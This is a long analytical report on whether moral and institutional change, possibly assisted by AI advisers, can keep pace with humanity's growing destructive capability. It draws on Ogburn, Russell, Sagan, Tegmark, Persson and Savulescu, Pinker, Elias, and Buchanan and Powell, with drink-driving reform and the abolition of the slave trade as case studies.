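# Whether AI-assisted moral and institutional change can outpace growth in destructive capability

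## What the question asks

Many writers hold that humanity's power to destroy grows faster than its ability to use power well. The claim is hard to test in that loose form, because "ability to use power well" might mean kinder people, better habits or stronger laws, and "faster" also has several meanings. People now consult AI systems about moral questions and use them to help groups reach agreement. If such systems could speed up moral and institutional change, there might be much less reason for this old worry.

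In this report, destructive capability means the amount of harm that people or machines can cause, whether or not they do. Moral progress means change for the better in moral belief, conduct or institutions. Any claim of moral progress needs a stated standard, because people who disagree about what is better will disagree about whether progress has happened.

### A century of the same worry

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn put the idea in a form that seemed measurable. He separated material culture (machines, buildings, goods) from the customs, laws and beliefs by which people adjust to it, and argued that the adjustment usually comes late, a delay he called cultural lag. His main test case was compensation for workers hurt in mines, factories and railways. Under the older law an injured worker had to sue and prove negligence, which suited a time of hand tools and few accidents.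 Ogburn estimated that American industry had outgrown this arrangement sometime between 1850 and 1870, but the states did not adopt compensation laws in large numbers until about 1915, a lag of 45 to 65 years. Assuming a steady accident rate, he estimated that about 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910.

Germany and Austria passed such laws in the 1880s, so countries with much the same machinery had very different lags. Ogburn could date the laws far more easily than the moment they became necessary, which was a matter of judgement, and the standard complaint against him was subjectivity. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the idea's history, argues that it survived the criticism because it let social scientists appear impartial while taking sides, and that it briefly revived with the coming of atomic power. The same complaint applies to every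 later version of the claim, because anyone who says that wisdom has come late must first decide when it was needed.

Ogburn wrote about delay, but the philosopher Bertrand Russell worried more about the purposes science would serve. In *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924), he argued that science lets the holders of power carry out their purposes more fully, which is a gain if the purposes are good and a loss if they are bad. He thought them mainly bad, because the strongest passions that people share as groups are hatred of other groups and rivalry with them. Russell imagined physiologists kidnapping the world's rulers and injecting them with benevolence, but saw that the physiologists would have to dose themselves first, or they would prefer to earn titles by injecting recruits with ferocity. "Only kindliness can save the world", he wrote, and people who knew how to produce it would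 not do so unless they were already kindly. The same circularity threatens any plan to use AI to improve people morally, since somebody has to want the improvement enough to build it and somebody else has to want it enough to use it.

Russell's other solution was an institution, a world government that he expected one group to impose by force and run despotically at first. A century later, neither that government nor the collapse he feared has come. Either there are ways to avoid collapse that he didn't list, or we have been lucky so far.

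Writing after the invention of nuclear weapons, the astronomer Carl Sagan argued in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that a species had, for the first time, become able to wipe itself out. He called the period after such a discovery the "time of perils", and guessed that some civilisations elsewhere survive it by limiting what they may do, while others perish. His best-known warning is that if we "accumulate only power and not wisdom, we will surely destroy ourselves", but he did not think the outcome was settled. He feared that dangerous technologies might already be too widespread and leaders too short-sighted, but he also pointed to a long record of social changes that nearly everyone had thought impossible. He noted too that science supplies both the threats and the remedies, the two "racing neck and neck". Part of his own remedy was to settle other worlds so that no single disaster could reach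 everyone, which requires rather little wisdom.

The image of a race is now most familiar from the cosmologist Max Tegmark's essay *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (December 2015). Tegmark accepted that wisdom has usually trailed technology, but argued that this used to be tolerable. People invented fire and later fire extinguishers, cars and later seat belts, and enough of them survived each mistake to learn from it. With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI, he argued, the first mistake might be the last, so societies have to "get things right the first time". This is a stronger claim than Ogburn's, because everyone assumed that history would continue after the lags he described, despite the harm they did.

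### Dispositions, norms and institutions

Tegmark blamed much of the trouble on incentives. People get stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing course alone although all would be better off if everyone changed together. He said people had escaped such traps before, first through evolved compassion and other cooperative traits, and then, when technology made those traits insufficient, by adding peer pressure, laws and economic systems.

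Moral and institutional change can involve dispositions, norms or institutions, and much of the disagreement about whether it can outpace destructive capability comes from confusing the three. A disposition is a person's lasting tendency to feel, judge or act in a certain way, such as partiality to kin or readiness to retaliate. A norm is a shared rule of conduct that people uphold by approval and disapproval. An institution is an organised set of rules and offices, such as a court, treaty or regulator, that shapes what people do regardless of their dispositions.

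Drink-driving in Britain is a case where conduct changed greatly while the most obvious disposition behind it did not. Luckin's *Anti-drink driving reform in Britain, c. 1920-1980* describes decades of legislative paralysis that ended only with the breathalyser in 1967. The Road Safety Act of that year set a limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. According to earlier research reviewed in Snortum's *Drinking-Driving Compliance in Great Britain* (1990), casualties fell sharply, but the effect seemed to wear off within months. The lasting improvement came in the 1970s and 1980s. Official figures begin in 1979, when 26% of road deaths occurred in collisions with at least one driver over the limit; by 1989, according to *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, drink-drive collisions* (2026), the share was 15%. The Department for Transport's *Life-saving drink drive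 law turns 50* (2017) puts drink-drive deaths at 1,640 in 1979 and 200 in 2015.

British alcohol consumption per adult more than doubled between the mid-1950s and the late 1990s, according to the Institute of Alcohol Studies. Its *Alcohol consumption* (2021) reports that consumption first exceeded ten litres per adult in 1997 and peaked at 11.6 litres in 2004. The average adult therefore drank more in 1997 than in 1979, yet the drink-drive share of road deaths roughly halved between 1979 and 1999.

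A legal limit, a roadside test and the threat of losing one's licence are institutional measures. The publicity campaigns that ran alongside them were meant to change the norm, and by 2017 the roads minister was calling the change in attitudes "profound". Snortum had only circumstantial evidence, and could attribute the change in behaviour only to some combination of legal threat, public education and moral persuasion. Litres of alcohol are also an indirect measure of just one disposition. Drivers may have come to care more about strangers on the road, and drinking figures would not show it.

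Drink-driving's share of road deaths has also shown no clear further fall since 1989, varying between 12% and 18%. It reached 18% in 2004, the peak year for drinking, which may be a coincidence or may be a sign that people's desire to drink still weakens compliance with the law. Courts in England and Wales convicted about 26,000 people of driving or being in charge of a vehicle while over the limit in 2025. This still counts as a success for road safety, but the same result would be dreadful for a technology with which one offender could destroy a city.

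### More harm per act, more people able to act

Destructive capability can grow because a single act does more harm, or because more actors become able to carry it out, which is called diffusion. Either can happen without the other. Nuclear weapons greatly increased the harm per act, but still only a few states have them. A published method that let any trained biologist make a known pathogen would add thousands of capable actors without making the worst possible outbreak any worse. Sagan worried about both kinds of growth, listing thermonuclear war beside the recent "deadly mating" of biological warfare with molecular biology.

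The two kinds of growth call for different remedies. When only a handful of governments hold a capability, they can bargain, inspect one another and sign treaties. The character of a few leaders also matters a great deal, so Russell's kidnapping physiologists would have had few people to target. Once a capability has spread widely, the average person's goodness matters much less than the conduct of the worst few. Suppose the number of people able to cause a given disaster rises from ten to ten thousand. For the overall risk to stay the same, each of them must become, on average, roughly a thousand times less likely to cause it, a change on a scale that few people who hope for moral progress have in mind.

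### Three meanings of "outpace"

Suppose AI does speed up moral and institutional change. Whether that change then outpaces destructive capability depends on the sense of the word.

In the literal sense, protective capacity outpaces destructive capacity if the ability to prevent harm grows at a higher rate than the ability to cause it over some period. Faster growth is weak evidence of safety, because protective capacity may have started far behind. If it started at a hundredth of destructive capacity on a common scale, and grew by 10% a year while destructive capacity grew by 5%, it would take about 99 years to catch up. The scale in this example is imaginary, since there is no agreed unit for wisdom.

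"Outpace" can also mean that moral and institutional change arrives before a particular danger causes its worst harm. In this sense, timing matters rather than growth rates. The response lag is the time between a danger becoming known and an effective norm or rule being in force. American compensation law came decades too late. The response to the chemicals known as CFCs was more successful. Sagan dates the discovery that they damage the ozone layer to 1974, and a worldwide ban on producing them was taking effect fifteen years later. Even a slow-moving society can respond in time if it has plenty of warning, but no society can move quickly enough without any. This is the sense of "outpace" that fits Tegmark's demand for wisdom in advance.

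In the most demanding sense, outpacing destructive capability means keeping the yearly risk of catastrophe low permanently. This risk, called the hazard rate, is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year if none has happened before. At a constant rate of 1%, the chance of getting through a century would be only about 37%. A society must therefore stay ahead of both present and future destructive capabilities, without letting its protections decay in between. Russell's world government might have achieved this if it had formed and held together, but it would have been a tyranny, which he hoped would soften.

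Britain's effort against drink-driving rates differently under each sense. It did well by rate of change, since drink-drive collisions fell by 78% between 1979 and 2024 while all reported collisions fell by 60%. It did badly by date of arrival, because the legal limit came only after decades of inaction. Its record on lasting low risk is mixed, because collisions levelled off well below the 1979 level but well above zero. Results with AI could differ in the same way. A system that halved every response lag would do very well by date of arrival but might do nothing about a persistent yearly risk from a capability that had already spread.

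### Where the positions part

Four positions dominate the argument.

1. Human moral dispositions evolved for life in small groups and, as the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue, change too slowly by traditional means to keep a technologically powerful species safe.
2. Norms and institutions can change what people do, and have often done so, while human nature stays much as it was.
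3. AI could speed up moral and institutional change by advising individuals, helping groups to agree and making institutions quicker and better informed.
4. Moral improvement cannot be enough however fast it comes, because a few exceptions with enough power, or a small yearly risk that never goes away, would eventually undo it.

Someone can hold the second and third together, and many do. The first and fourth are both gloomy, but they respond to different evidence. Proof that moral change can happen quickly would damage the first and leave the fourth almost untouched, while proof that destructive capability can be kept in few hands would do most damage to the fourth. The factual questions that divide the positions are these:

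- Has violence declined over the long run, and if it has, did people change or did their circumstances?
- How long have past moral and institutional changes taken, counting from the time when the problem was known?
- How fast is destructive capability growing, and how much of the growth is diffusion?
- Do AI advisers, meaning AI systems that a person consults about what to do, improve moral judgement, and does conduct follow?
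- When AI summarises views, drafts common statements or mediates in a group discussion, does the agreement last once the discussion is over?
- Can AI make institutions act sooner, and on the considered values of the people they serve?
- Is there any measure on which moral and institutional change can be set against destructive capability, so that "faster" has a definite meaning?

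## The case that human nature changes too slowly

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the best-known case that moral change is too slow in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can do harm more easily than they can do good.
2. Technology has magnified the power to harm, to the point where a few people could end worthwhile life on Earth.
3. Human moral motives suit life in small groups with simple tools.
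4. Moral education and liberal democracy will probably not correct those motives in time.
5. Scientists should therefore look for biomedical ways to strengthen them, such as drugs or genetic engineering.

Critics have mostly disputed the conclusion. The steps leading to it matter more to whether moral change can keep up with destructive capability, because someone could accept all of them and still prefer a different remedy.

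### Why harm is easier than help

Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that it is easier to kill people than to save them. Anyone with a car in a crowded city could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but most drivers will never have the chance to save as many. To save lives, a person has to be there when something threatens them and be able to stop it. Persson and Savulescu add that complex things are fragile in general. A living body depends on countless conditions, and the loss of any one of them can kill it.

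The bioethicist John Harris, whose *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) attacked an earlier version of the argument, found this claim absurd. He pointed out that a vaccine goes on saving lives permanently. Persson and Savulescu replied with the example of smallpox, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization took from 1967 to 1977 to eradicate it, and had to reach every country, however badly run. Persson and Savulescu argue that someone who released a modified virus in every major airport could kill as many people much sooner, and with less medical knowledge than it takes to discover a vaccine.

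Persson and Savulescu are probably right that it is easier to do harm than good, but this was true long before the atomic bomb, and people have learned to live with it. Drivers hardly ever steer into crowds. Pilots, doctors and chefs could kill hundreds of people, and Persson and Savulescu themselves note that laws and security measures discourage them from doing so. The easier it is to do harm, the better such restraints have to be. Whether they are good enough depends on how much harm a single failure can cause.

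The worst possible failure is what Persson and Savulescu call Ultimate Harm, an event that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. A nuclear war that killed most of humanity but left survivors able to rebuild would not qualify. Nobody can provide an equally large benefit, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever. Someone who stops a madman from using a doomsday machine today may have to stop another tomorrow.

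A small number of states acquired the means of Ultimate Harm around the middle of the last century. Persson and Savulescu expect many more people, "perhaps millions", to acquire them in this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism. A tiny malevolent fraction of those people would be enough to cause Ultimate Harm. The figure of millions is a guess, and the weapons part of the argument depends heavily on it. Persson and Savulescu speculate that technical progress became bad on balance once it supplied these means, and will remain so until people can handle them responsibly. They do not want to halt science, though, because they are counting on it to find the remedy.

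### Motives made for small groups

In a magazine essay that condenses the book, Savulescu and Persson (2012) say that for most of human history people lived in groups of no more than about 150. They argue that several dispositions that served people well in such groups are now dangerous. They discuss the consequences for climate change much more fully than those for weapons, so some of what follows on weapons is extrapolation.

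One obstacle is a bias towards the near future. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, distinguish this bias from reasonable doubt about whether distant events will happen. People feel great relief when a painful operation is put off by a day, although the delay makes the operation barely less likely. The bias made sense when the most urgent threats were nearby and no tool had effects that lasted for generations. It now leads voters to care more about this year's fuel prices than about climate damage that will mostly come late in the century. With weapons, it favours a government that wants a military advantage now over one that worries about who will have the same weapon in fifty years.

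People are also partial, caring most about close family, then about friends and others they deal with regularly, and very little about strangers. Evolution explains this fairly easily, since relatives share genes, and anyone equally generous to everyone would have been easy to exploit. This partiality matters for climate change because rich countries have produced most of the emissions, but poor countries will suffer most of the harm, and most of the victims have not been born. When resources run short, indifference to outsiders can turn into hatred. Persson and Savulescu cite Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s and fear something similar between states with weapons of mass destruction. They therefore think climate change could lead to Ultimate Harm through such conflict, even though a hotter climate might not cause it by itself.

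People feel about as much sympathy for one suffering person as for a hundred, so the help they will offer each victim falls as the number of victims rises. Climate change will have many victims, and sympathy for them is weaker still because they are faceless. A weapon that could kill ten million people may likewise feel hardly more alarming than one that could kill a million.

Finally, people feel responsible for what they directly cause, and much less so for what they let happen or bring about together with others. Nobody who takes a short cut across a lawn feels that they have destroyed it. Billions of people contribute to climate change, each by an imperceptible amount, and the engineers, officials and taxpayers behind a nuclear arsenal are in much the same position. But the same disposition discourages someone from releasing a pathogen, because ordinary morality condemns direct killing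 more strongly than almost anything else.

If the average voter became somewhat kinder and more far-sighted, climate policy might improve a great deal, because climate change results from ordinary people acting on ordinary motives. But a lone attacker would be as dangerous as before unless those voters also demanded better controls on dangerous materials.

### How slow is "too slow"?

Persson and Savulescu claim that motives are much harder to change than conduct or professed beliefs, so traditional methods will change motives little in the few generations available. They do not believe that human conduct is fixed. In *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out* (2012), a chapter of the book, they write that people are "not biologically or genetically determined" to go on consuming until resources run out. They also accept that a society's norms greatly shape its members and that radical social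 revolutions are conceivable.

*Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* (2017) calls a trait hard-wired if it has a genetic basis and appears under normal social conditions. Its clearest example is parents' preference for their own children, which no argument or social pressure seems likely to remove. The paper compares moral education to learning English. More exposure helps a lot at first, but the gains level off, and hardly anyone ends up writing like Shakespeare.

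Moral change is slow because character is harder to pass on than knowledge. Each generation inherits the mathematics that earlier ones wrote down, and almost anyone can operate a powerful machine after brief training, but children have to develop moral character mostly from the beginning. A society can therefore improve its official doctrine, for example by rejecting racism, long before the new belief is strong enough to govern what people do under pressure. Persson and Savulescu think people today may be somewhat better than their ancestors, but they argue that moral improvement in the 2,500 years since the first great moral teachers has come "nowhere near matching" technical progress.

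This comparison is weaker than it looks, because for most of those 2,500 years few children anywhere went to school. The period is therefore a poor test of what moral education could do if a society seriously tried it on everyone. Persson and Savulescu also write that children who grow up in a more altruistic society would probably become lastingly more altruistic, and that this process could reinforce itself. If so, upbringing can quite quickly change how much people care about others, even if they will always favour their families.

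Democracy adds another obstacle, since a majority has to be willing to make sacrifices. Drawing on the work of Jared Diamond, Savulescu and Persson say that societies that restrained themselves in the past either were small enough for everyone to know everyone or had a wise dictator. Defenders of democracy sometimes cite the jury theorem, which shows that a large group can be wiser than its members. If 10,001 people vote independently and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Savulescu and Persson note that the theorem also works in reverse. If bias lowers each voter's chance to 49%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. But real voters talk to each other and follow the same news, so their judgments aren't independent, and neither the 98% nor the 2% is realistic.

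### The evolutionary evidence

Some of the evidence that moral motives have a biological basis comes from studies of animals and twins. The primatologist Frans de Waal found that capuchin monkeys often refused to continue a task if a partner got a better reward, such as a grape instead of cucumber. Björn Wallace and colleagues had twins play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Identical twins closely resembled each other in what they offered and what they would accept, but fraternal twins did not.

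This is reasonable evidence that genes contribute to differences between people who live in similar societies, but we can infer little from it about how far the average could move if the society changed. Height, for example, is highly heritable, yet average height rose considerably in many countries during the twentieth century.

*On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* (Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio, 2021) disputes both parts of the evolutionary argument for pessimism about moral change. The first part is a mismatch theory, which holds that a trait that suited ancient conditions is harmful in modern ones. The second is the assumption that evolved traits change slowly. Archaeologists have not found evidence of widespread warfare between groups in the Upper Palaeolithic, when small warring bands are supposed to have shaped our morality. The warlike peoples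 usually cited as models of that life were not hunter-gatherers. Some living hunter-gatherers belong to networks about ten times larger than the usual figure of 150. Several studies have also found no link between loyalty to one's own group and hostility to others.

They add that mismatch theorists tend to find whichever primitive instinct suits their politics. The economist Friedrich Hayek also thought that instincts left over from hunting bands endangered modern society, but he worried about the demand for a just distribution, which he saw as a threat to free markets. Persson and Savulescu start from the same story about the Stone Age but draw nearly the opposite conclusion, and want to strengthen people's sense of justice.

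This criticism damages the evolutionary explanation more than the worry that human nature changes too slowly. People plainly favour their families and neglect the distant future, wherever those habits came from, and Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio point out that cultural habits can be hard to change too. Pessimists need direct evidence of how quickly such dispositions change under good conditions, which theories about the Pleistocene cannot provide.

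### Would a treatment work?

Persson and Savulescu define moral bioenhancement as biomedical methods of strengthening two motives, altruism and a sense of justice. They concede that anything worthy of the name is "practically impossible at present". The early findings they review are mixed at best. In one set of experiments, people who inhaled the hormone oxytocin became more willing to sacrifice someone of another race than someone of their own race to save a group. In another, people on the antidepressant citalopram divided money more fairly, but related work on serotonin, the brain chemical that citalopram affects, suggested that such drugs might also make people easier to exploit.

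These results fit the objection in Nicholas Agar's *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* (2015). Agar accepts that the goal is coherent, and imagines a treatment that would give everyone the moral outlook of the environmentalist Rachel Carson. But he doubts that any pill would improve moral judgement directly. Real treatments would act on some ingredients of moral thinking and leave others alone, and Agar thinks this imbalance would almost inevitably make people worse in some respects. More sympathy without more impartiality, for example, could increase nepotism. Persson and Savulescu trace the sense of justice largely to tit-for-tat, the habit of repaying favours with favours and injuries with injuries, and strengthening that habit would not obviously make nuclear powers safer.

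They accept much of this. They agree that stronger altruism can lead to bad decisions unless moral reasoning directs it, and that anger must be proportionate to the offence. They also have no prospective treatment that would make people's concern less partial, rather than just stronger. Greater concern for distant strangers, the effect they most need for climate change, would therefore still have to come largely from education and argument.

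Harris objected mainly on grounds of freedom, arguing that people who could not choose to do wrong would deserve no credit for doing right. Persson and Savulescu reply that an enhanced person would act for the same reasons as the most conscientious people do now, and nobody thinks those people are less free. Their reply seems right, but it doesn't answer the political question of who decides on the treatment and for whom.

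The people most likely to do harm have the least reason to accept treatment meant to make them more moral. Suppose a million people could each cause a catastrophe and ten of them want to. If a perfect treatment reached a random 99% of the million, an average of 0.1 dangerous people would remain. If all ten refuse it, all ten remain dangerous, however many other people are treated. Compulsion is the obvious answer. *An Unfit Future* (Coyne, 2018) reports that Persson and Savulescu stipulated it in 2008 but had apparently dropped it by the time of their later book. In that book they still propose treating some children, arguing that nobody asks children to consent to moral education either. Even if every government agreed, treating children would do nothing about dangerous adults for a generation.

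They also recognise the circularity that troubled Russell, which is that the people who give the treatment need it themselves. They call this the bootstrapping problem. They have no solution to it, and they warn against placing too much hope in the treatment.

Lewis Coyne's own objection is that they misunderstand technological harm, especially in the ecological crisis. Drawing on the philosopher Hans Jonas, he rejects the view that technology is a neutral tool, dangerous only when people misuse it. The chance that someone will use a nuclear weapon depends on the military system around it. Much environmental damage comes from ordinary shopping, and buyers don't see the pollution and rubbish it causes. A kinder shopper who cannot see the damage, or has no alternative product to buy, will go on buying much the same things.

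One of Persson and Savulescu's own examples supports Coyne here. They observed that few people bought hydrogen cars because the cars were expensive and there was nowhere to refuel, and that neither would change until more people bought them. This coordination problem would stop even a highly moral person from buying one. They also doubted that China's government would have an incentive to support clean cars through the unprofitable early years. China has since become the world's largest maker of electric cars, with heavy state support and no apparent change in its drivers' morals.

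### What would rule out the alternatives

Persson and Savulescu expect traditional moral education to play a part, "perhaps the largest part", and want societies to use it more than they do. They never say that biomedical treatment should replace other methods. They describe their proposal as cautious, and allow that education or institutions might succeed first and make treatment unnecessary. They advise exploring every option because the danger is so great. This position is much easier to defend than the claim that moral change by other methods must come too late, which requires several further assumptions.

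The case that human nature changes too slowly holds only if institutions cannot steer people much beyond what their motives already support. Persson and Savulescu count people as morally better only if they try harder to do right for its own sake, so obeying a rule from fear of punishment does not qualify. A British driver who stays sober only to keep a licence has not improved by that standard, though pedestrians are as safe as if the driver had. Persson and Savulescu accept that punishment works, but reply that voters with present-day motives will not elect politicians who impose sacrifices for foreigners and future people. This reply is somewhat persuasive for climate change and global poverty, but much less so for controls on pathogens or weapons, which protect the same voters who make the sacrifices. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue more broadly that institutions can get good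 conduct from people whose sympathies remain narrow.

For the argument to hold, the slow pace of past change would also have to continue whatever new methods people invent. Persson and Savulescu cannot consistently assume this, because their own proposal is meant to speed up change. If education is too slow to meet the deadline, a treatment that does not yet exist may well be slower. They admitted in 2011 that developing one might take too long. In 2025, *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* was still only a plan to review the ethical arguments about one class of drugs, and philosophers still dispute what would count as moral improvement.

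Persson and Savulescu also claim that although people have used mathematics to build calculators, they cannot use moral competence to build devices that help later generations to be moral. If they are right, people cannot build an AI adviser that reliably improves its users' conduct.

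## The case that norms and institutions can change conduct without changing human nature

Persson and Savulescu judge moral change by people's motives. The psychologist Steven Pinker looks at conduct instead, and thinks it has improved enormously while human nature has stayed the same. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), he argues that violence of nearly every kind has declined over the centuries. Other scholars dispute the size of the decline, but his explanation is still relevant because it describes how people with the same inborn motives can behave very differently.

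### Motives for violence and for restraint

In *A History of Violence*, a talk based on his book, Pinker (2011) lists several motives for violence: exploitation of people who are in the way of what someone wants, the drive for dominance, revenge, and ideology. The book adds sadism, according to *Swords into Syllogisms*, a review in The New Atlantis. Pinker suspects ideology may have done the most harm. If people believe a perfect world will last forever, almost any amount of killing can seem worthwhile, and anyone who resists looks infinitely wicked.

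In Pinker's account, self-control, empathy, reason and the moral sense can restrain people from violence. The moral sense can also promote violence, since it includes loyalty to the tribe and obedience to authority as well as fairness. He claims that circumstances have increasingly favoured the motives for restraint.

His best evidence that violent motives survive comes from surveys of American university students, who commit very little violence. About 15% of the women and a third of the men said they frequently fantasised about killing someone they disliked. The surveys show that peaceful people still have violent impulses, but not whether those impulses are as strong as they were in 1300, because there are no comparable surveys from that time.

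### Pinker's five causes

Pinker's first cause is the state, which can make attacking a neighbour worse than living in peace. Suppose two neighbours each gain 4 from peace. Either could gain 8 by a surprise attack, in which the victim would lose 40, and in open war each would lose 20. Attacking is then the better choice whatever the other does. If a state penalises attackers by 10, a surprise attack yields −2, and peace becomes the better choice towards a peaceful neighbour. Each neighbour still has to trust the state to restrain the other, since being caught unprepared remains the worst outcome. Courts also prevent some cycles of revenge by settling quarrels in which both sides exaggerate their own innocence.

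Rulers don't have to be kind to reduce violence. Pinker compares early emperors to a farmer who stops his cattle from killing one another because dead cattle are a loss to him. He also points out that violence returns where the state is weak or absent, as in failed states and among drug gangs, which can't take business disputes to court.

Commerce raises the value of peace by making other people worth more alive than dead. If trade added 10 to what each neighbour gained from living peacefully, they would have a reason not to attack even without a fine. Trade gives no protection against an attacker who wants nothing his victims could sell him.

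The third cause is feminisation, or "the rise of female-friendly values", as Matthew Taylor described it in his report on a lecture by Pinker. Men commit most violence, so a culture in which women have more influence should glorify it less.

Pinker also thinks sympathy widened as people who read history, journalism and fiction got into the habit of seeing through other people's eyes. He cites experiments by Daniel Batson and others in which reading a person's words increased empathy for that person and for the group they represented. The timing fits fairly well. Printers had become about 25 times more efficient by 1700, and most Englishmen could read in the eighteenth century, when European states began to abolish judicial torture and cut back the death penalty.

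Pinker's last cause, which he calls perhaps the most profound, is reasoning. Education and public argument push people to think more abstractly, which makes it harder to justify a rule that favours only oneself. People may also come to see violence as a problem to solve rather than a contest to win. His evidence is mostly correlational. For example, scores on the most abstract parts of intelligence tests rose during the twentieth century, and more educated people commit fewer violent crimes.

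States and markets can restrain people whose sympathies have not changed. Reading and argument can give people new dispositions, such as caring about foreigners, even though their genes are the same. Pinker's theory contradicts Persson and Savulescu more directly than the phrase "human nature has not changed" suggests, because if he is right about reading, motives can change within a few generations.

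A reviewer in Commonweal complained that Pinker has no integrated historical explanation, and that "violence" is too broad a category for a single explanation. This seems fair, because with five causes to choose from, it is easy to find one that fits any past decline, but much harder to predict which would prevent the next disaster.

### How self-control becomes a habit

Pinker borrowed part of his account of the state from the sociologist Norbert Elias, whose book *The Civilizing Process* appeared in German in 1939. As Linklater and Mennell (2010) explain in *Norbert Elias, The Civilizing Process*, Elias studied European books of manners from the thirteenth to the eighteenth century. He found that people became more easily ashamed or embarrassed about bodily functions and violence, and he linked this to the growth of states.

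Medieval warriors depended on their own weapons for safety, so being quick to fight was an advantage. Successful rulers then gained monopolies of force and taxation, which helped support each other. Within their territories, people had less reason to fear sudden attack. Meanwhile, towns, money and specialised work made everyone dependent on more strangers, and anyone who could not control their temper was at a disadvantage. Nobody planned these changes, but restraint that began under outside pressure gradually became part of people's personalities, with shame enforcing it even in private.

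Elias thought that institutions had changed people's dispositions. If he was right, dispositions can change without a change in biology, but the process he described took about five centuries.

In *The Theory of the Civilizing Process and Its Discontents*, Goudsblom (1994) lists four standard objections to Elias: he treats history as having a goal, he is Eurocentric, he gets Europe wrong, and recent trends refute him. Linklater and Mennell quote the earth scientist Peter Westbroek, who answers the charge of Eurocentrism by comparing court etiquette to *E. coli*, the gut bacterium that biochemists studied to learn about life in general. The comparison only partly answers the charge, because biochemists went on to confirm their findings in other species, and Elias's theory needs the same kind of test against states outside Europe.

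For weapons of mass destruction, the theory's biggest gap is that no state has a monopoly of force over other states. Elias called the result a double bind, in which groups that cannot appeal to a superior power remain exposed to one another's violence. Van Benthem van den Bergh (2023) writes in *Norbert Elias and the human condition* that Elias was convinced this bind would prove stronger than the shared danger of nuclear war. Van Benthem van den Bergh had expected that danger to restrain the great powers. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which fits his expectation but could also be luck.

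### A morality that responds to danger

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer an explanation of why the same kind of mind can produce generosity towards strangers in one place and hatred of them in another. They focus mainly on inclusive morality, which does not limit moral concern to one's own race, nation or species, or to those who can return a favour.

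Buchanan and Powell compare exclusive morality, the opposite of inclusive morality, to the armour of the water flea. Some water fleas grow spines and helmets only if they detect traces of predators in the water while they are developing, because armour uses energy and slows them down. Buchanan and Powell suggest that hostility to outsiders likewise develops in response to signs of attack, infectious disease or fierce competition for resources. Hostile groups also lose chances to trade, intermarry and form alliances, so natural selection would therefore have favoured people who could adjust to their surroundings. They add that this response varies by degree, and that safety makes inclusive morality possible but does not guarantee it.

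Buchanan and Powell draw some of their evidence from economic experiments using the ultimatum game. Joseph Henrich and colleagues found that people from societies with developed markets were much more likely to divide money fairly with a stranger than people from societies without them. Buchanan and Powell infer that markets encourage norms of fairness, though fair-minded societies may also find it easier to develop markets. Sharing a windfall is also very different from showing restraint in a war.

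Their main targets are the writers they call evoconservatives, who infer moral limits from evolution. Buchanan and Powell separate four claims that these writers tend to run together:

- Inclusive morality is only an aspiration and has no practical effect.
- It may take hold for a while but cannot last.
- It has already reached its limit, or soon will.
- It will meet resistance from older tendencies.

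They largely accept the claim about resistance and reject the others. They argue that a trait produced by natural selection need not be rigid. For example, some plants have evolved to grow tall in a crowded forest and wide in an open field. They also point to what Buchanan and Powell call the inclusivist anomaly. Many people now make real sacrifices to protect animals and severely disabled people, who can neither repay them nor retaliate. The standard theory that morality evolved to help groups cooperate and compete does not predict this, so it is a poor guide to how far moral concern can extend. They criticize "evoliberals", who want moral progress but think it needs biomedical help to loosen evolved constraints, on similar grounds.

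This is a good argument against anyone who claims to know where the limit is, but the limit might still be low. Buchanan and Powell themselves say that favouritism towards one's own group varies less between cultures than hostility to outsiders does. Greater safety may therefore do more to reduce hostility than to create concern for distant people. That would help with war, where hostility matters a lot, but much less with climate change, where the usual problem is indifference.

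### The abolition of the slave trade

The British campaign against the slave trade, which became a national movement in 1787, shows how changes in belief, law, interest and enforcement can combine. Buchanan and Powell call its success one of the greatest instances of moral progress.

The abolitionists worked hard to change people's beliefs. To refute the claim that Africans could not reason, they arranged speaking tours and paid for publications by people who had escaped slavery. They circulated drawings of the conditions on slave ships and supplied clergymen with ready-made sermons. Cheap printing and growing literacy carried their message much further than speeches alone could have. They faced open racism, and many opponents also predicted economic ruin or violence by freed slaves.

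An Act of 1807 banned the slave trade throughout the British Empire but left slavery itself legal in the colonies. Parliament abolished colonial slavery in 1833 and set aside £20 million to compensate the owners, but nothing for the people they had enslaved.

Historians disagree about how much economic interest Britain sacrificed by ending its slave trade. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the Caribbean sugar economy was already in decline, so Britain gave up little. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the trade was still valuable when Parliament ended it. If Drescher is right, moral pressure overcame a substantial economic interest. Even so, national interest sometimes helped the abolitionists. In 1806 they won a ban on supplying slaves to foreign colonies, which they presented largely as a measure against Britain's enemies in the war with France. Enslaved people also made slavery harder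 to maintain by rebelling, above all in the revolution that created Haiti.

Enforcement took much longer than legislation. Parliament made slave trading a felony in 1811, but although the campaign had persuaded the British public, Britain had to use force to stop foreign slave traders. Over about half a century, the Royal Navy seized some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people off West Africa. Traders still carried more than two million other people across the Atlantic after 1807, many of them to Brazil, which suppressed the trade only after 1850, under pressure from British warships.

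We can't tell from this one case how much each change contributed, because they happened close together in a country that was also becoming richer and more literate. Brownstein and Kelly (2019), in a review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, argue that such apparently sudden victories probably relied on norms and informal institutions that had been developing for millennia. Historians also remember abolition because it succeeded, so a fair test would include moral campaigns that failed.

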